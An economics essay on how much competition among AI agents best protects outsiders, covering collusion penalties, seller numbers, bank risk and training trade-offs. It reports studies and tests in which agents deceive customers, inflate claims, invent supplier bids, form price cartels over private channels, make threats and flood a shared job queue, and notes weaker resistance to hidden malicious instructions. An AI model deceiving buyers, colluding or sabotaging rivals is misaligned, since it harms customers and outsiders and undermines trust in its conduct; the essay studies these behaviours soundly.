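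They drew on earlier work about customs unions. Suppose a country can import a shirt from one neighbour for $10 or from another for $12, and it puts a $5 tariff on both. Shoppers buy the cheaper shirt for $15, and the treasury keeps $5. If the country drops the tariff on the second neighbour only, shoppers switch to that neighbour's shirt and pay $12. They save $3 and the treasury loses $5, so the country is $2 worse off on each shirt even though it removed a tariff.

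Penalties for AI agents' owners could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent expects its owner to gain $800 from colluding, $700 from attacking a rival and $300 from honest competition. An expected penalty of $200 on collusion alone makes attacking the most profitable choice. If collusion costs outsiders $2,400 and an attack costs them $5,000, the penalty leaves them $2,600 worse off. Honest competition becomes the most profitable choice only when the expected penalty is more than $500 for collusion and more than $400 for an attack.

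Partial remedies can still work. If the attack had cost outsiders only $1,000, the same $200 penalty would have helped them. The regulator has to predict what the agents would do instead of colluding, which is harder when they can choose among many actions.

### The amount of competition and the means

Outsiders want agents to compete as hard as possible on price and quality, but not to use sabotage or deception at all. A single scale can't represent both preferences, so let *p* be how hard the agents compete on price and *a* how hard they attack each other, each from 0 to 10. Harm is then 24(10 − *p*)² + 8*a*², which is zero when *p* is 10 and *a* is 0. The first model has a trade-off only because it uses one variable, *x*, for both *p* and *a*.

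In practice, price competition and attacks may rise and fall together, since an agent under pressure to win may use whatever works. But separating them even partly helps outsiders a lot. In the first model, cutting all rivalry from 10 to the ideal 7.5 saves outsiders $200 a day. If the agents instead keep competing fully on price but attack half as hard, the spillover drops from $800 to $200, saving outsiders $600 a day.

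The distinction between means doesn't settle every case, because some actions are harmful only in large amounts. In Anthropic's congested job queue, each agent was doing its job by submitting requests, and the harm came from sending 30 a second. A limit on the number of requests would have stopped them, but a rule against sabotage would not. When agents share a resource that can run out, the amount of competition is the problem.

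Deception is a harder test of the idea that an intermediate degree of competition protects outsiders best. If pressure to win customers reliably teaches agents to lie to them, then even competition on price and quality may lead to deception.

### Agents trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning one. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. They prompted the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of misconduct.

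The table shows the share of messages with each kind of misconduct before and after training with text feedback.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
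| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. In a post about a bombing that killed at least 78 people, a trained model raised the number to 80.

Most of the increases are small. Qwen's rate of product misrepresentation went from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose most clearly, nearly tripling, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Campaign disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

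The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. For elections, the summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's. In sales, training barely improved Qwen's results against the untrained version, yet Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 520 times out of 925, but they couldn't check the descriptions against the products. El and Zou note that real users might know more than simulated ones and punish false claims. For example, a customer who receives a plastic case described as silicone can return it and leave a bad review.

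The experiment also never varied the amount of competition. The audience always chose between two messages, so the results can't show whether ten competitors would have lied more than two. They do show that training on an audience's approval can reward false claims the audience can't detect. A monopolist that trained its model to maximise sales might get the same result.

A second experiment found far more deception, even before the agents had adapted to competition. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent knew its own abilities and costs, while the client saw only what the bidders said. With no instruction about honesty, agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single bids, depending on the model. When rivals could question each other over several rounds, the rate was still 80% to 92%.

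The agents then reviewed a past session and rewrote their own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, one model, Qwen, went from winning 12% of contracts to 56%, and it also made more false claims. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception. But deception rates were already near 90% at the start, so competition could not have made many more agents lie, and most of the deception must have had another cause.

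More lying didn't always win more contracts. When Kimi and Qwen bid against each other, explicit permission to deceive raised the share of statements containing a falsehood from 36% to 62%, but the measured win rate fell from 80% to 66%. A client who can spot exaggeration makes honesty more profitable without reducing the number of bidders.

Training can also change an agent's honesty without changing its commercial task. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes agents working for businesses whose interests conflicted with their customers', for instance over a refund. One model deceived customers in 21% of cases. Training that favoured the business raised this to between 23% and 25%, and training that favoured honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%. The researchers call these small changes directional evidence rather than a confirmed replication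 of their main results. But the changes suggest that a developer can reduce deception without telling its agents to compete less.

Honest agents may earn less than dishonest ones. In the latest round of the vending-machine test, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times. TechRepublic reports that the model also invented bids from suppliers. Andon Labs found that the more honest Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus models at running the business. Owners who choose agents by profit will therefore tend to favour those that cheat, unless customers, courts or marketplaces make cheating expensive.

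### More sellers

A regulator can't set *x* directly, but it can influence how many sellers a market has, for example by blocking mergers. More sellers tend to weaken collusion, but they also spend more in total when they fight over a prize.

We can combine the two effects using the economist Augustin Cournot's model, in which each seller chooses how much to sell and takes the others' sales as given. In the example market, *n* such sellers charge 20 + 80/(*n* + 1) dollars. Suppose they also fight over a web address worth $1,600 and spend what the raffle formula predicts.

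| Sellers | Price | Buyers' loss | Spending on the fight | Total harm at $1 of damage per dollar spent | Total harm at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $47 | $1,778 | $800 | $2,578 | $3,378 |
| 3 | $40 | $1,400 | $1,067 | $2,467 | $3,533 |
| 5 | $33 | $978 | $1,280 | $2,258 | $3,538 |
| 10 | $27 | $555 | $1,440 | $1,995 | $3,435 |
| Very many | $20 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $3,200 |

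No damage rate makes an intermediate number of sellers best for outsiders. If each dollar of fighting does $1 of damage, they do best with as many sellers as possible, and at $2 they do best with a monopoly. Each new seller adds less to the spending on fighting than the one before, and this effect shrinks faster than the effect on the price, so once adding a seller helps outsiders, adding more keeps helping. This result depends on the raffle formula. If the fight got sharply worse as more agents joined, an intermediate number could be best.

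Experiments with AI sellers give less consistent results. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, prices were higher with three sellers than with two. But Garra added a third seller that ignored the others and drew its prices at random from around $1.47, and prices fell. Under the more collusive prompt, the two language-model sellers charged about $1.33 on average, down from $1.73 and below that market's competitive price of $1.38. This effect was stronger than that of a warning or of deducting damages, although there were only seven runs per condition.

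Garra cautions that prices this low may reflect "excessive competitive pressure". But each unit cost the sellers $1, so they still made a profit, and nothing in the experiment suggests that anyone outside the market lost. The more useful lesson is that the effect of a new seller depends on what kind of seller it is. A third seller that couldn't coordinate lowered prices, whereas a third agent running the same model as its rivals had helped to raise them. The choice of model also matters when the number of sellers stays the same. When Lee had four sellers run the same model, they captured between none and 79% of a full cartel's extra profit, depending on the model.

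### Innovation and banks

The evidence that an intermediate level of competition is best is stronger for innovation than for price. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British companies' patents with the level of competition in their industries and found the most innovation at intermediate levels. They argue that companies level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while companies far behind may give up if fierce competition leaves little to gain from catching up. If the same is true of products that AI agents develop and sell, too much competition could hurt customers even without sabotage.

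Banking is a closer parallel to spillover, because a failed bank can harm depositors, other banks and taxpayers. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo's *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) describes two opposing effects. When banks compete for borrowers, they charge less interest, and borrowers with cheaper loans take fewer risks and default less often. But the banks also earn less from the borrowers who repay, and they need that income to cover their losses on those who default.

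Suppose a bank pays its depositors 2% interest, has no other money and loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults. The middle column below follows from these assumptions, and the default rates in the third column are invented for illustration.

| Interest on loans | Most defaults the bank can survive | Defaults in a bad year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9% | 10% | Fails |
| 6% | 3.8% | 3% | Survives |
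| 3% | 1.0% | 2% | Fails |

A bank that cuts its loan rate from 12% to 3% has far fewer borrowers default, but it is left with almost no income to absorb the remaining losses. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, loan rates fall as the number of banks grows. The reduction in defaults is the stronger effect when there are few banks, and the loss of income is stronger when there are many, so the risk of bank failure tends to fall and then rise as banks are added.

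That result is theoretical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Gabriel Jiménez, Jose Lopez and Jesús Saurina tested it on Spanish banks in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (2013). They found support for a curved relationship when they measured how concentrated the market was. When they directly measured banks' power over loan prices, the results better fitted an older theory in which more competition means more risk.

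Even if the U-shape is right, it describes only the risk of bank failure. Borrowers also benefit from the lower interest rates that competition brings, so the best number of banks for outsiders as a whole is higher than the number that makes banks safest.

AI sellers could have a similar problem with thin profits. In the example market, competing sellers earn nothing above their costs. If one shop's agent does $5,000 of damage to a hosting company's customers, the shop may close instead of paying. A regulator could fix this without letting sellers overcharge by requiring them to carry insurance, much as banking regulators require banks to hold capital.

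### When remedies conflict

Measures against exploitation can make agents more aggressive, and measures against fighting can make it easier for them to collude. For example, Anthropic suggested a shared forum to prevent agents from flooding a job queue, but in its pricing game, agents with a private channel used it to agree on minimum prices.

A marketplace could reduce the conflict by making the channel public. Agents can agree publicly to take turns using a server, whereas a cartel has more to lose if customers can read its messages. In the shared codebase, agents settled their fights through notes that people could also read. With a public channel, agents could still match prices without messages, as some did in the pricing game by watching a listings board, but the marketplace wouldn't be giving them a private place to negotiate.

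Training creates a similar conflict. Developers want agents that other agents can't exploit, but Anthropic linked cartels and threats in the vending-machine test to training for this purpose combined with business training. The company left both kinds of training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it was markedly more honest than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent, but somewhat less robust in several settings, including against attacks that hide malicious instructions in text the agent reads. Anthropic says safeguards outside the model close this gap in practice.

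Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, and the models may differ in other ways, so the change doesn't show exactly which training had which effect. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often than earlier models, which contradicts Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared.

Developers might try to reward agents in a way that mixes cooperation and competition. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to one another, which would make large-scale collusion easier. Competitive training may encourage conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents. A developer could reward agents for a shared result according to how much each contributed, but Anderson expects this to encourage agents to claim credit falsely, leave the work to others or hide what they have done so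 that nobody can copy it. Mixed rewards may therefore cause problems that neither cooperation nor competition would cause alone.

The same difficulty arises in deciding how readily agents should trust each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one. To choose correctly, they had to trust a member who knew something the others didn't. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%.

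Making an agent more suspicious would help in the first test and hurt in the second. Anthropic notes that people avoid this tradeoff by trusting selectively, with help from courts, reputations and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so an agent can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Dealing with a rival also requires selective trust. Outsiders gain when an agent believes a rival's sincere promise to stop attacking and lose when it accepts that rival's proposal to fix prices. An agent set halfway between trust and suspicion could reject some good truces and accept some bad deals.
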